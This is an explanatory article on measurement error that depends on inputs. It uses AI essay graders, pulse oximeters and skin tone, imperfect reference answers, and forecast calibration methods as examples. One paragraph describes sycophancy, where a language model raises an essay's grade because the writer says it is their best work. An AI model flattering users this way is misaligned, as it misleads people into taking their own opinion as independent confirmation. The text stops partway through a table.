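# How far to trust an instrument whose errors depend on its inputs

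## Random error, constant bias and error that depends on the input

Measurement error is the difference between what an instrument reports and the truth about what it measures. Instruments here include thermometers and scales, but also blood tests, weather forecasters, human examiners and AI models that mark essays. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), through which eight international organisations agree on the concepts of measurement science, also counts some purely computational processes as measurement in its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023). Under the guide, a measurement should also include a comparison with a measurement standard and a statement of uncertainty, and an AI model's answer has neither until somebody supplies them.

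People often summarize an instrument's errors by their average. Suppose two bathroom scales both read 2 kg too high on average. One reads 2 kg too high for everybody. The other is right for the lighter half of the household and reads 4 kg too high for the heavier half. Subtracting 2 kg corrects every reading on the first scale. On the second, it leaves every reading wrong by 2 kg, including those that were right before.

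AI essay graders behave like the second scale. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) score 1,000 essays by US school students from 1 to 6. One of them, Kimi-K2.6, had an average error of only −0.01 points against the human scores, even though it squeezed its scores towards the middle, as every other model did. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that human raters had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that human raters had scored 1. Rangel and Davalos point out that a model that squeezes scores can reach much the same agreement coefficient as one that adds a point to every score, and that subtracting a constant removes only the added point.

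### The terms

A reading is the number, label, probability or answer that an instrument reports. The true value is the quantity or fact that the reading should match. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) notes that, on the usual view of error, nobody can know the true value in practice, so computing an error requires a reference value, the best independent determination available. For essays, that is normally a score from human raters, which may itself be wrong.

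Random error varies from one repetition to the next and averages towards zero. Bias, or systematic error, is the part of the error that remains when someone repeats the same measurement. The JCGM reserves "bias" for an estimate of the systematic error, but most writers use it for the error itself.

Bias can vary in size. The official definition covers error that ["remains constant or varies in a predictable manner"](#), and *Distinguishing Constant and Variable Bias in Systematic Error* (Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss, 2025) proposes an error model for clinical laboratories that separates constant bias from variable bias. Input-dependent error is bias whose size or direction changes with the true value, the circumstances, the evidence supplied or the wording of the request.

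An influence quantity is something other than the true value that changes the reading. JCGM's example is the temperature of a micrometer, a tool for measuring small lengths, when it is used on a metal rod. The rod's own temperature may not be an influence quantity, because it can be part of the definition of what is being measured, as in "the length of this rod at 20 °C". A correction compensates for a known bias by adding a number, multiplying by a factor or looking up a table. Because the bias is estimated, the correction has its own uncertainty. JCGM adds that systematic errors and their causes can also be unknown, in which case no correction can be applied.

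"Calibration" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Instrument calibration establishes how readings relate to reference values, then uses that relation to turn a new reading into a result. Probability calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In AI Standards Hub's example, a forecasting model is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the occasions for which the model gives a 70% chance. A forecaster can have perfect probability calibration without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one, for example by announcing a 30% chance every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days.

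The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a workshop on AI whose participants saw a need for terms that both the metrology and AI communities recognise.

### An invented essay grader

A made-up instrument with known errors makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose an AI model grades essays from 0 to 100 according to this rule:

reading = 20 + 0.7 × true score + 6 (if the essay is long) + random error

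The random error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of readings fall within 5 points of the value given by the rest of the formula. The bias is 20 − 0.3 × true score for a short essay and 26 − 0.3 × true score for a long one.

| True score | Short essay: average reading | Bias | Long essay: average reading | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 48 | +8 | 54 | +14 |
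| 60 | 62 | +2 | 68 | +8 |
| 67 | 67 | 0 | 73 | +6 |
| 80 | 76 | −4 | 82 | +2 |
| 90 | 83 | −7 | 89 | −1 |
| 100 | 90 | −10 | 96 | −4 |

The grader overrates weak essays and underrates strong ones, with the switch at a true score of about 67 for short essays and about 87 for long ones.

This grader's average error depends as much on the class as on the grader. In a class of short essays with a mean true score of 67, the average error is zero, no matter how widely the scores vary. If the mean is 50, the average error is +5. A teacher might measure that +5 and then subtract 5 points from every essay in a stronger class, with a mean of 80. The average error in that class was already −4, and the correction makes it −9.

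The harm these errors do depends on what the teacher wants. Compressing the scale keeps short essays in the same order, apart from the random error, so a teacher who only wants to rank short essays loses little. The bonus for length does change the order when long and short essays are ranked together, because six points of reading correspond to 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6, points of true score. A long essay worth 60 therefore reads 68 on average, slightly higher than a short essay worth 68.

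Suppose the teacher grades a short essay 25 times and averages the readings, and the essay's true score is 90. If the random errors are independent, the standard deviation of an average of *n* readings is 5 / √*n*, which is 1 point for 25 readings. The average settles close to 83. The typical (root-mean-square) error drops from 8.6 points to 7.1, and more repetition can't bring it below 7. A single reading has about an 8% chance of reaching 90, while the average of 25 has almost none. Yet the average looks far more trustworthy, because it would hardly change if the teacher repeated all 25 gradings.

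Many AI graders do not even show the random part. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, ran their models at temperature zero, a setting under which a model always picks its most probable next word, so that the same essay should get the same score again. Perfect consistency of this kind is no evidence of accuracy. Nor does it help to grade more essays. As EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* puts it for research on disease, systematic error would be present even in an infinitely large study. (EFSA is the European Food Safety Authority.)

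Unlike the real graders, the invented one favours long essays. The median model that Rangel and Davalos tested scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. Some of that is probably due to the squeezed scale. Human graders gave longer essays much higher scores, so a grader that ignored length and only pulled scores toward the middle would also appear to mark long essays down. The invented rule separates these two effects, which are seldom separate in real data.

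### What the error can depend on

In the simplest case, the error depends on the true value. A thermometer that reads 2% high is right at 0° and two degrees too high at 100°. The factor of 0.7 in the essay grader also makes the error depend on the true value, and so does the compression of scores by the real models, whose scores typically had 0.62 times the spread of the human ones.

Skin tone is an influence quantity for a pulse oximeter (the fingertip device that estimates blood oxygen), as length is for the invented grader. Style can be another. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI scores with human ones and finds that the model Qwen 2.5 72B consistently scored essays with informal language or non-native phrasing too low. In mathematics, both models in the study gave near-perfect marks to most answers regardless of wording.

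Whether something is an influence quantity depends on the definition of the quantity being measured, as with the temperature of the rod. If a rubric rewards full development of an argument, some of the effect of length belongs in the true score. If human raters simply like long essays, the error is in the reference value. Rangel and Davalos raise this second possibility, suggesting that models that give length less weight may follow the rubric more closely than the raters do.

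An error can also depend on the evidence supplied. An employer who judges a candidate by letters that the candidate chose will usually judge too favourably, however carefully the employer reads. An AI model may summarise five drug trials correctly and still give a wrong answer about the drug because the person asking left out five others that found no benefit. Instructions are part of the input too. Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B scored school essays 0.39 points too low on average when the prompt gave little more than the scale, but only 0.05 too low when it contained the full rubric. On essays by learners of English, which had separate scores for six traits, the full rubric lowered the same model's scores further, moving its bias from −0.66 to −0.83. A user therefore cannot assume that a prompt will have the same effect on a different kind of essay.

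The error can also depend on the asker's stated view. Language models can shift their answers towards what the asker seems to believe, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. A model with this fault might give an essay 75 when the request is neutral and 82 when the writer adds that it is their best work. The writer may then mistake the higher grade for independent confirmation, when it partly reflects their own opinion.

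Finally, errors can be correlated across instruments. Two clocks set by the same wrong station clock will agree with each other and both be wrong. In the essay study, at least two thirds of the models gave a score that was off by two points or more on each of 36 of the 1,000 essays, so a second model's score on one of those essays would most likely have repeated the mistake.

### Classical and Berkson error

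Statisticians distinguish two kinds of random error by asking what the error is independent of. In classical error, the true value stays put and the readings scatter around it, as when an imprecise device measures the same person several times. In Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the reading stays put and the true values scatter around it. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* gives the standard situation: researchers assign every member of a group the group's average exposure, say to radiation, and the individual exposures vary around that figure. The spreads differ accordingly, as *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) sets out:

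- classical: variance of readings = variance of true values + variance of error
- Berkson: variance of true values = variance of readings + variance of error

These errors matter when a researcher uses the readings to estimate a relationship, such as the one between diet and disease. Classical error in a single measured quantity flattens the relationship. In a simple linear regression, the slope is multiplied by (variance of true values) / (variance of readings), so if the error varies as much as the true values, the estimated slope is half the real one. When other variables in the analysis also contain error, the estimate can be biased in any direction, according to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*. Berkson error makes a linear slope less precise but leaves it right on average, provided the error carries no extra information about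 the outcome and is uncorrelated with the other variables in the analysis. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, warn that Berkson error may still bias the estimate in log-linear models, which are common in studies of disease risk.

Berkson error matters for AI models because best guesses have this kind of error. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022) explain in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* that if one estimates each true value by the average true value among cases with the same evidence, the remaining error is Berkson error. Best guesses therefore vary less than the true values do. An ideal grader working from imperfect evidence would, on average, overrate the essays with the lowest true scores and underrate those with the highest, yet its errors would average zero among essays it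 gave the same score.

So a squeezed scale is not a defect in itself. If the invented grader marks a class of short essays whose true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 67 and a standard deviation of 11, its readings are almost exactly the best guesses of the true scores, and essays that it scores at 80 have an average true score of 80. If the same grader marks a class with the same mean but a standard deviation of 20, essays that it scores at 80 have an average true score of about 84.

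### Differential and non-differential misclassification

When readings are labels, the corresponding distinction is between non-differential misclassification, where the rate of wrong labels is the same in the groups being compared, and differential misclassification, where the rate differs.

Suppose 60% of essays at school A and 40% at school B meet a standard, and an AI model labels each essay as a pass or a fail. If, at both schools, the model fails 20% of the essays that meet the standard and passes 20% of those that don't, it passes 56% of essays at A and 44% at B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but A still leads. Now suppose B's students write longer essays, and the extra length leads the model to pass half of B's substandard essays instead of 20%. It then passes 62% of essays at B and still 56% at A, so the weaker school ranks higher.

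Non-differential misclassification usually shrinks a difference, while differential misclassification can shrink, exaggerate or reverse it. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* mentions recall, a familiar source of differential error in medicine. People who have fallen ill may remember their past diet differently from people who have not.

Crude measurement usually hides effects, but Cooper and colleagues list exceptions, including cases where errors in exposure and outcome are correlated because both come from one questionnaire. They also describe a study of silica dust and lupus. With detailed job histories, exposed workers had 2.9 times the risk of others. When the researchers used standard occupation codes instead, the estimate was 0.4 times. The samples left wide margins of error around both figures, but a reader who assumed that crude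 measurement only hides effects would have wrongly concluded from the second that the dust protects people.

### Dependence on something the user can see

What a user can do about the error depends on whether they can observe the feature of the input that affects it. Essay length is easy to handle because the teacher can count words, compare long and short essays separately with reference scores, and take about 6 points off the long ones. The asker's stated view is even easier to handle because the asker can leave it out of the request.

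The user can't see the true score, but a user who knows the grader's rule can work backwards from the reading to estimate it. As the two classes with different spreads show, the best estimate also depends on which scores were likely to begin with, so the user needs to know something about the class as well as the grader.

Errors from selected evidence are harder to correct. Five favourable drug trials look the same whether they are the only ones run or the best half of ten. Because the user cannot tell selected cases from unselected ones, they cannot measure a separate bias for each kind or correct the case at hand. They can try to find out whether anything was left out, for instance by checking a public register of trials, or find a source that does not depend on the same selection. If neither is possible, an honest answer has to state a wider uncertainty.

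Whether the user can see an input can also depend on record-keeping. A nurse can see a patient's skin tone, but a researcher may later work from a file that omits it. Someone else may also know what the user doesn't. Whoever picked the five trials knows about the other five, and may have picked them for their effect on the answer. If so, the error will tend to be in the same direction every time that person supplies the evidence.

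## Measuring the error against a reference, condition by condition

When an instrument's error depends on its input, a calibration study has to compare readings with reference values separately in each condition where people will use the instrument.

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the core text of the guide that metrologists call the GUM, advises anyone who recognises a systematic effect from an influence quantity to measure it and, if it is large relative to the accuracy they need, correct for it. JCGM assumes that people have corrected the result for every significant effect they recognise and have made every effort to find such effects. These effects are hard to find because an unnoticed one adds to the error but not to the stated uncertainty, so JCGM recommends varying all the relevant quantities as far as is practicable and revising the mathematical model of the measurement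 whenever the data show that it is incomplete.

The GUM also discourages leaving a known bias in place and quoting a wider uncertainty instead. Pavese (2012), in *Corrections and input quantities in GUM-compliant models*, partly disagrees. He argues that if the size of the bias is poorly known, correcting the reading is riskier than widening its uncertainty.

### Designing the study

The first step is to choose a reference that is much more accurate than the instrument and whose errors have different causes. For a pulse oximeter, the usual reference is a sample of arterial blood analysed by a laboratory device called a co-oximeter. For an AI essay grader, it might be the average score of several trained raters who have not seen the AI's score. A rater who has seen the AI give an 82 will tend to give a score close to 82, so the study will understate the AI's error.

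The quantity being measured also needs a definition precise enough for the accuracy required. For example, a study that aims to measure an essay grader's bias to within one point must first decide whether a fuller essay deserves a higher score.

The next step is to list suspected influence quantities, which can come from how the instrument works, users' complaints and the cases with the largest errors. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, repeats a list from an earlier safety warning: poor circulation, skin pigmentation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish. For an AI grader, the list might include the essay's length, topic and dialect, the grader's prompt, and anything the request says about the writer. The user controls the last two and can measure their effect without reference scores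 by having the same essay graded twice with the request worded differently.

The study then needs enough cases, with a wide spread of true values, in each condition. If all the long essays are also good, no analysis can separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. The researcher therefore has to look for weak long essays and strong short ones.

With the data in hand, the researcher fits the reading as a function of the reference value and the condition. For the invented essay grader, a suitable equation is

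reading = a + b × reference score + c × (1 if long) + d × reference score × (1 if long)

Here *a* and *b* describe how the grader uses the scale for short essays, *c* is the bonus for length at a reference score of zero, and *d* is how much that bonus changes with the quality of the essay. A large enough study with accurate reference scores would give values close to 20, 0.7, 6 and 0. Leaving out the last term would make the fitted bonus the same for every essay, even if the true bonus varied. Real instruments may also need curves instead of straight lines.

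The FDA recommends two precautions that also suit tests of AI models. The accuracy test should not include people whose data the manufacturer used to develop the device's calibration curve. The analysis should include missing and invalid readings, with a count of them. If an AI grader refuses to mark essays about self-harm, for example, dropping the refusals would hide that gap in its record.

Finally, the researcher states the range over which the result holds. For an AI grader, this might be reference scores from 40 to 95, essays of 200 to 1,200 words, students aged 14 to 18, one prompt and one version of the model. JCGM recommends check standards, which are fixed items that the user remeasures from time to time. For the grader, these could be fifty essays with known scores, graded again after the provider updates the model.

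### How many cases each condition needs

If the random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the average error of *n* cases has a 95% margin of 1.96 × 5 / √*n*. Setting the margin at 1 point gives

*n* = (1.96 × 5 / 1)² ≈ 96

Measuring the error in four conditions, such as long and short essays on each of two topics, takes about 384 cases in total. Four times as many would be needed to halve the margin of error, or to keep the same margin if the random error were twice as large.

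Comparing conditions takes more cases than measuring each one. If two biases each have a margin of 1 point, the difference between them has a margin of 1.4 points. Bringing that down to 1 point takes 192 cases in each condition.

The figure of 96 also holds only if the bias is the same throughout the condition. The invented grader's bias falls by 0.3 points for each point of true score. In a class whose true scores have a standard deviation of 11, this adds a spread of 3.3 points to the errors, and a researcher who takes a simple average needs about 138 essays for the same precision. Fitting the line removes the extra spread, but then the margin of 1 point applies only near the average true score. With 96 essays and an average true score of 67, the margin for an essay worth 90 is 2.3 points. If the researcher picks essays more evenly along the scale, so that their true scores have a standard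 deviation of 20, that margin shrinks to 1.5 points.

Repeated readings of one case do not count as new cases. Suppose 96 oximeter readings come from 12 patients, eight from each, and half of the variance in the errors comes from lasting differences between patients. The readings then carry about as much information as 21 independent ones (96 / (1 + 7 × 0.5)).

A representative sample contains few cases of a rare condition, and the rare conditions may be the ones that matter. If 5% of essays are both long and excellent, a representative sample of 384 contains about 19 of them, and the margin of error for their bias is 2.2 points. Getting 96 would take a representative sample of about 1,920. Oversampling the rare condition provides those 96 with a smaller total sample. Weighting each condition's average error by how common the condition is in actual use then gives the overall average error.

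### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

The EXAKT study followed most of this procedure for five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to COVID patients at home. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. The researchers deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a representative sample would have contained. Staff measured skin tone with a handheld spectrophotometer, taking four measurements on the back of each patient's hand, whereas earlier studies had often used ethnicity or colour charts as a stand-in. They then calculated an angle from the skin's lightness and yellowness, which is above 55° for very light skin and below −30° for dark skin.

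Staff put two of the five models on fingers of the same hand, noted the readings and immediately took arterial blood. The 5,656 blood samples gave 11,018 pairs of one reading and one reference value. Martin and colleagues then fitted curves to predict the reading from the device, skin tone, true oxygen saturation and haemoglobin level, and let the effect of skin tone differ between devices and between oxygen levels.

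At the same blood oxygen, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with typical dark skin (−44°) than for one with typical light skin (46°), depending on the device. All five devices also read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, the same pattern as in the AI essay graders. Darker skin therefore increased the error for patients with low oxygen and could reduce it for patients with high oxygen. The root-mean-square error, the usual measure of accuracy, showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

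Pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen more often in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin. NHS guidance told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less. Martin and colleagues counted how often a device read above 94% when the blood sample showed 92% or less. This happened between 1.2% and 26.9% of the time for light skin, depending on the device, and between 7.6% and 62.2% for dark skin. Each device's rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin, though false alarms were rarer.

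These results are strong evidence of a difference between skin tones around the level where patients have to decide whether to seek help. They are weaker evidence about severe oxygen shortage, because only 95 of the 5,656 blood samples had a saturation that rounded to less than 88%. Patients with dark skin made up a sixth of the study, so they would have supplied about 16 of those samples if their share was the same. The researchers could choose patients by skin tone but not by how low their oxygen would fall, so their estimates for severe cases are imprecise.

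The reference also limited the study to intensive care patients, who already had a tube in an artery from which staff could take repeated samples. The devices are meant for people at home, though. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can worsen the bias from skin tone, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary use.

### How a small bias multiplies missed cases

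If patients have a true saturation of 91%, a reading above 94% would wrongly reassure them. Suppose a device's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. Without bias, the device gives such a reading only when the random error exceeds +3 points, which happens 7% of the time. With a bias of +1 point, the random error only has to exceed +2 points, and the device misses 16% of these patients. The bias more than doubles the missed cases but raises the root-mean-square error only from 2.0 to 2.2 points.

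The device's existing bias also matters. A device that reads 2 points too high misses 31% of the same patients, and one more point raises this to 50%. This is a smaller proportional increase, but it adds more missed patients. In EXAKT, too, each device's overall bias largely determined how many cases it missed.

More random error also adds to the missed cases. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, used pooled figures from earlier studies. The average error was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, and the standard deviations were 4.48 and 3.80. They calculated that, among patients with a reading of 94%, 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients would have a true saturation below 88%. If only the average error differed, the figure for Black patients would be about 10%, so the wider spread accounts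 for roughly half of the gap.

Benner and colleagues assume that the errors have the same distribution at every reading, which is hard to reconcile with the squeezed scales in EXAKT. Even so, their model estimates that Black patients have 2.1 times the overall risk of hidden low oxygen, close to the 1.84 times observed in the pooled studies.

### Why skin pigment changes the reading

An oximeter sends red and infrared light into the tissue. The pulse makes part of the returning light vary with each heartbeat, and the device compares the two colours:

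R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

Blood that is low in oxygen absorbs more red light, so R rises as oxygen falls. The device converts R into a reading with the formula C₁ − C₂ × R, whose constants come from tests on volunteers.

Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, tested the effect of pigment using pigs that have dark and pale skin side by side. They lowered the pigs' oxygen saturation from 100% to about 70%, recorded the light signals from both kinds of skin and took about ten arterial samples in each run. For the same fall in oxygen, R changed less on dark skin, because the pulsing part of the red signal responded less while the infrared signal was almost unaffected. A device that uses the same constants for everyone will therefore report too small a fall on dark skin, and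 its overestimate will grow as oxygen drops. Laboratory studies in people have found the same pattern.

The experiment used only two pigs and produced six usable runs. Its sensors measured reflected light, whereas fingertip clips usually measure light that has passed through the finger. Still, the experiment gives a physical reason to expect that the effect of skin tone depends on the true value, the kind of dependence that the *d* term represents in the essay grader's equation.

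Benner and colleagues propose a somewhat different mechanism. The light-emitting diodes in an oximeter produce a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones, so the red light that reaches the blood is shifted towards longer wavelengths. At those wavelengths, blood with and without oxygen absorbs light more similarly, which lowers R and raises the reading. If they are right, developing the calibration curve on more people with dark skin would shift the error to people with light skin, whose readings would be too low. Their remedy is a light source with a single wavelength. They estimate its benefit by extrapolating from published data, not by testing a device.

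### Where the US rules stand

According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard for oximeters asks for observations from only 10 people, makes no demands about skin tone and relies on the root-mean-square error alone. FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 asks for much more:

- at least 150 healthy participants and 3,000 paired measurements
- at least 25% of participants in each of three skin-tone groups
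- at least 30% of the pairs in each of three ranges of blood oxygen, from 70% to 100%
- a difference in bias between skin tones of less than 1.5 points when saturation is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%

The quotas directly address conditions with too little data. In a laboratory, researchers can choose the true blood oxygen level by having volunteers breathe air with less oxygen, which was not possible in EXAKT. Martin and colleagues think the limit of 1.5 points may be too loose, because the differences they measured were no larger than that but were still associated with large differences in missed cases.

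The guidance is still a draft. The Federal Register (2025) invited comments until 10 March 2025. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included oximeters only on a list of documents under construction. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the guidance is now a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so the agency will do it if resources permit. Even a final version would contain only non-binding recommendations for manufacturers.

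### When the reference is wrong

Blood analysers are accurate enough that a large disagreement usually means the oximeter is wrong. Human answers are a weaker reference, and their errors matter more as AI models improve. Suppose the reference answers are wrong 4% of the time, independently of the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, reference errors cause about one disagreement in seven. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, they cause about two in three, and the model appears to be wrong about 6% of the time.

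A reference can also be incomplete. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations, with answers from the experts who contributed the calculations. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98% right. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found that two problems didn't fully specify their conventions, and the grading key allows for the choices the agents made. Chandra and colleagues warn that other ambiguities may have gone unnoticed. With 50 problems, each mistake in the key can move a score by 2 percentage points.

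Random errors in the reference are classical errors, so they flatten the fitted line and can make a good instrument seem to compress the scale. Suppose the true scores of a class have a standard deviation of 11, and the human scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 5. The fitted slope is then the true slope multiplied by 11² / (11² + 5²), or 0.83. An unbiased grader would seem to underrate the best essays, because random error put some essays among those with the highest human scores. The compressed scores that Rangel and Davalos found may be partly due to this effect. A researcher can estimate its size by having two raters score the same essays independently. Half the variance of the difference between their scores is the variance of one rater's random error.

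Comparing two raters does not reveal a bias they share. If human raters add 4 points to long essays, a study that uses their scores as the reference will find that the hypothetical grader has a length bonus of 3.2 points instead of 6, and more essays will only make the wrong figure more precise. Finding the bias requires a different kind of reference, such as raters who score each part of the argument separately against a rubric.

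### Settling disagreements fairly

Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the reference favours the AI model. The recheck can raise the model's score but can't lower it, because nobody rechecks the answers where the model and the reference made the same mistake.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions and disagrees with the reference on 40. Adjudicators find that the model was right in 15 of these cases, the reference in 20 and neither in five. Correcting for this lowers the model's error rate from 10% to about 6%. Suppose the adjudicators also check a random 60 of the 360 agreements and find that both answers were wrong in two. That suggests about 12 shared mistakes among all the agreements, which raises the error rate to about 9%. This estimate is very rough, since two cases in 60 are compatible with anything from about two to 40 shared mistakes, but leaving out shared mistakes would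 mean assuming there are none.

The reference and the instrument are more likely to make the same mistakes if the reference is not independent. Some of the experts in TheoPhysEval used AI tools to help solve their own problems. Chandra and colleagues mention this because answers may have leaked to the models, but a tool could also have led an expert and an agent into the same error.

The adjudicators should not know which answer came from the model, so someone else can put both answers into the same format and show them in random order. This is easier with numerical answers, because it is hard to tell who produced a bare number. Chandra and colleagues used numerical answers so that they would not need another AI model as a judge. If there is time, adjudicators should work out the answer themselves, or run an independent check such as a simulation, before seeing either answer.

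The adjudicators also need to be able to decide that both answers are wrong, that both are acceptable or that the question is unclear. The researchers should set the rules before anyone sees the disagreements. They should then regrade every model with the corrected key, since a key corrected only where one model's answers differed from it would favour that model. Publishing the scores under both the old and the new key lets readers see how much the adjudication changed the results.

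## Scoring a forecaster whose bias varies with the question

Forecasts have an unusually good reference, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. But a user can learn very little about a forecast from one outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been right. Bias in probabilities shows up only across many forecasts, and its apparent size depends on which forecasts the user groups together.

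### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25, and somebody who is always certain and right scores 0. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

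In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts. Sort the *N* forecasts into groups by stated probability, with all the 10% forecasts in one group, all the 20% forecasts in another, and so on. Group *k* has *n*ₖ forecasts at probability *p*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of its events happened. The share across all the questions is *o*. Then

Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

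The first sum, reliability, measures how far the forecaster departs from probability calibration, so a high value is bad. The second sum, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions and is highest when half of the events happen. The split is exact if all forecasts in a group are identical, and approximate if an analyst groups forecasts over a range, such as 60% to 70%.

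Suppose a forecaster says 50% on 100 technology questions, of which 30 resolve yes, and on 100 geopolitical questions, of which 70 resolve yes. The forecasts are 20 points too high for technology and 20 points too low for geopolitics, but the overall record looks perfectly calibrated because half of all the events happen. Someone who knew only how often each class of question resolves yes could forecast 30% and 70% and get a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the forecaster's 0.25.

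| Forecasts | Questions scored | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | All 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 50% | Either class alone | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 30% and 70% | All 200 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The missing 0.04 counts as poor resolution when the classes are pooled and as poor calibration when they are scored separately. A user who sees only the pooled figures therefore can't tell a forecaster with no information from one whose opposite biases cancel.

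These biases matter to anyone who uses the forecasts for one class. An investor who pays 50 cents for contracts that pay $1 if a technology event happens will lose an average of 20 cents on each. As with the essay grader, the average error also depends on the mix of cases. If 150 of next year's 200 questions are about technology and the rates within each class stay the same, the forecasts will be 10 points too high on average.

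### Requiring calibration in many groups at once

A user could check the calibration in each class separately, but classes overlap. One question may be about technology, concern China and resolve within a month. Multicalibration, which the computer scientists Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed in 2018, deals with this overlap. The user lists the groups in advance and chooses a tolerance α. For every group *S* on the list and every forecast level *v*, the forecasts must satisfy

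|average of (*y* − *p*) among cases in *S* with forecast *v*| ≤ α

The definition makes an exception for combinations with very few cases, which nobody could check.

An analyst can adjust any set of forecasts until it meets this condition. The analyst finds a group and a forecast level with a gap larger than α, shifts those forecasts by the gap, and searches again, because the shift may have opened a gap in an overlapping group. The search has to end, because shifting a fraction *w* of the forecasts by a gap *g* lowers the Brier score by *w* × *g*², and the score can't fall below zero. In the example, lowering the technology forecasts by 0.2 lowers the overall score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Raising the geopolitical forecasts by 0.2 lowers it by another 0.02, so the two shifts together bring the score from 0.25 to 0.21.

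With multicalibrated forecasts, a user who knows only that a question belongs to a listed group can trust the stated probability to within α. This guarantee doesn't extend to unlisted groups. A forecaster can be calibrated on technology and on China but still be 20 points too high on Chinese technology, if errors elsewhere in both groups compensate. Multicalibrated forecasts also aren't necessarily informative. If the groups don't overlap, a forecaster can achieve multicalibration just by stating each group's usual rate.

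The main difficulty is getting enough data. An observed frequency based on *n* cases has a 95% margin of up to 1.96 × 0.5 / √*n*, so checking one group at one forecast level to within 5 points can take 384 resolved questions. Six topics with ten forecast levels each would take about 23,000. Overlapping groups require fewer additional questions, because the same question counts towards its topic, its region and its time horizon. Checking many groups produces more false alarms, but the number of cases needed to guard against them grows slowly. For the 5-point margin to hold for 1,000 combinations of group and forecast level at once, each combination needs about 1,650 cases instead of 384. Enough cases are hardest to collect for rare groups, just as they are for rare kinds of essay when a researcher measures a grader's bias.

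### Bias, information and noise

The bias, information and noise (BIN) model, which Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers published in 2021, breaks the difference between two forecasters' scores into those three components. In the model, an event happens when a hidden, normally distributed quantity is above zero, and the forecaster has an imperfect signal of that quantity. Bias is a constant shift in the signal, information is the part of the signal's variation that tracks the hidden quantity, and noise is the rest of the variation. An analyst can estimate all three from a set of forecasts and outcomes, then calculate how much each contributes to the expected Brier score.

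Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied BIN to GPT-OSS-120B, an older open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained five versions on 7,076 news questions with known outcomes, giving the model only articles from before each question's cutoff date. The model produced eight forecasts for every question, and the training made the reasoning behind the better-scoring ones more likely. The versions differed only in the scoring rule. All five rules are proper, but they penalise errors differently. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives a very large penalty when an event happens that the forecaster called nearly impossible, while Beta(8,8) gives most weight to errors around 50%.

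Turtel and colleagues then tested the models on 965 new questions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across ten bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. The last three columns show how much each kind of improvement reduced the estimated Brier score, as a share of the untrained model's score.

| Trained on | Brier score | Calibration error | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
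| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.186 | 0.110 | | | |
| Logarithmic rule | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
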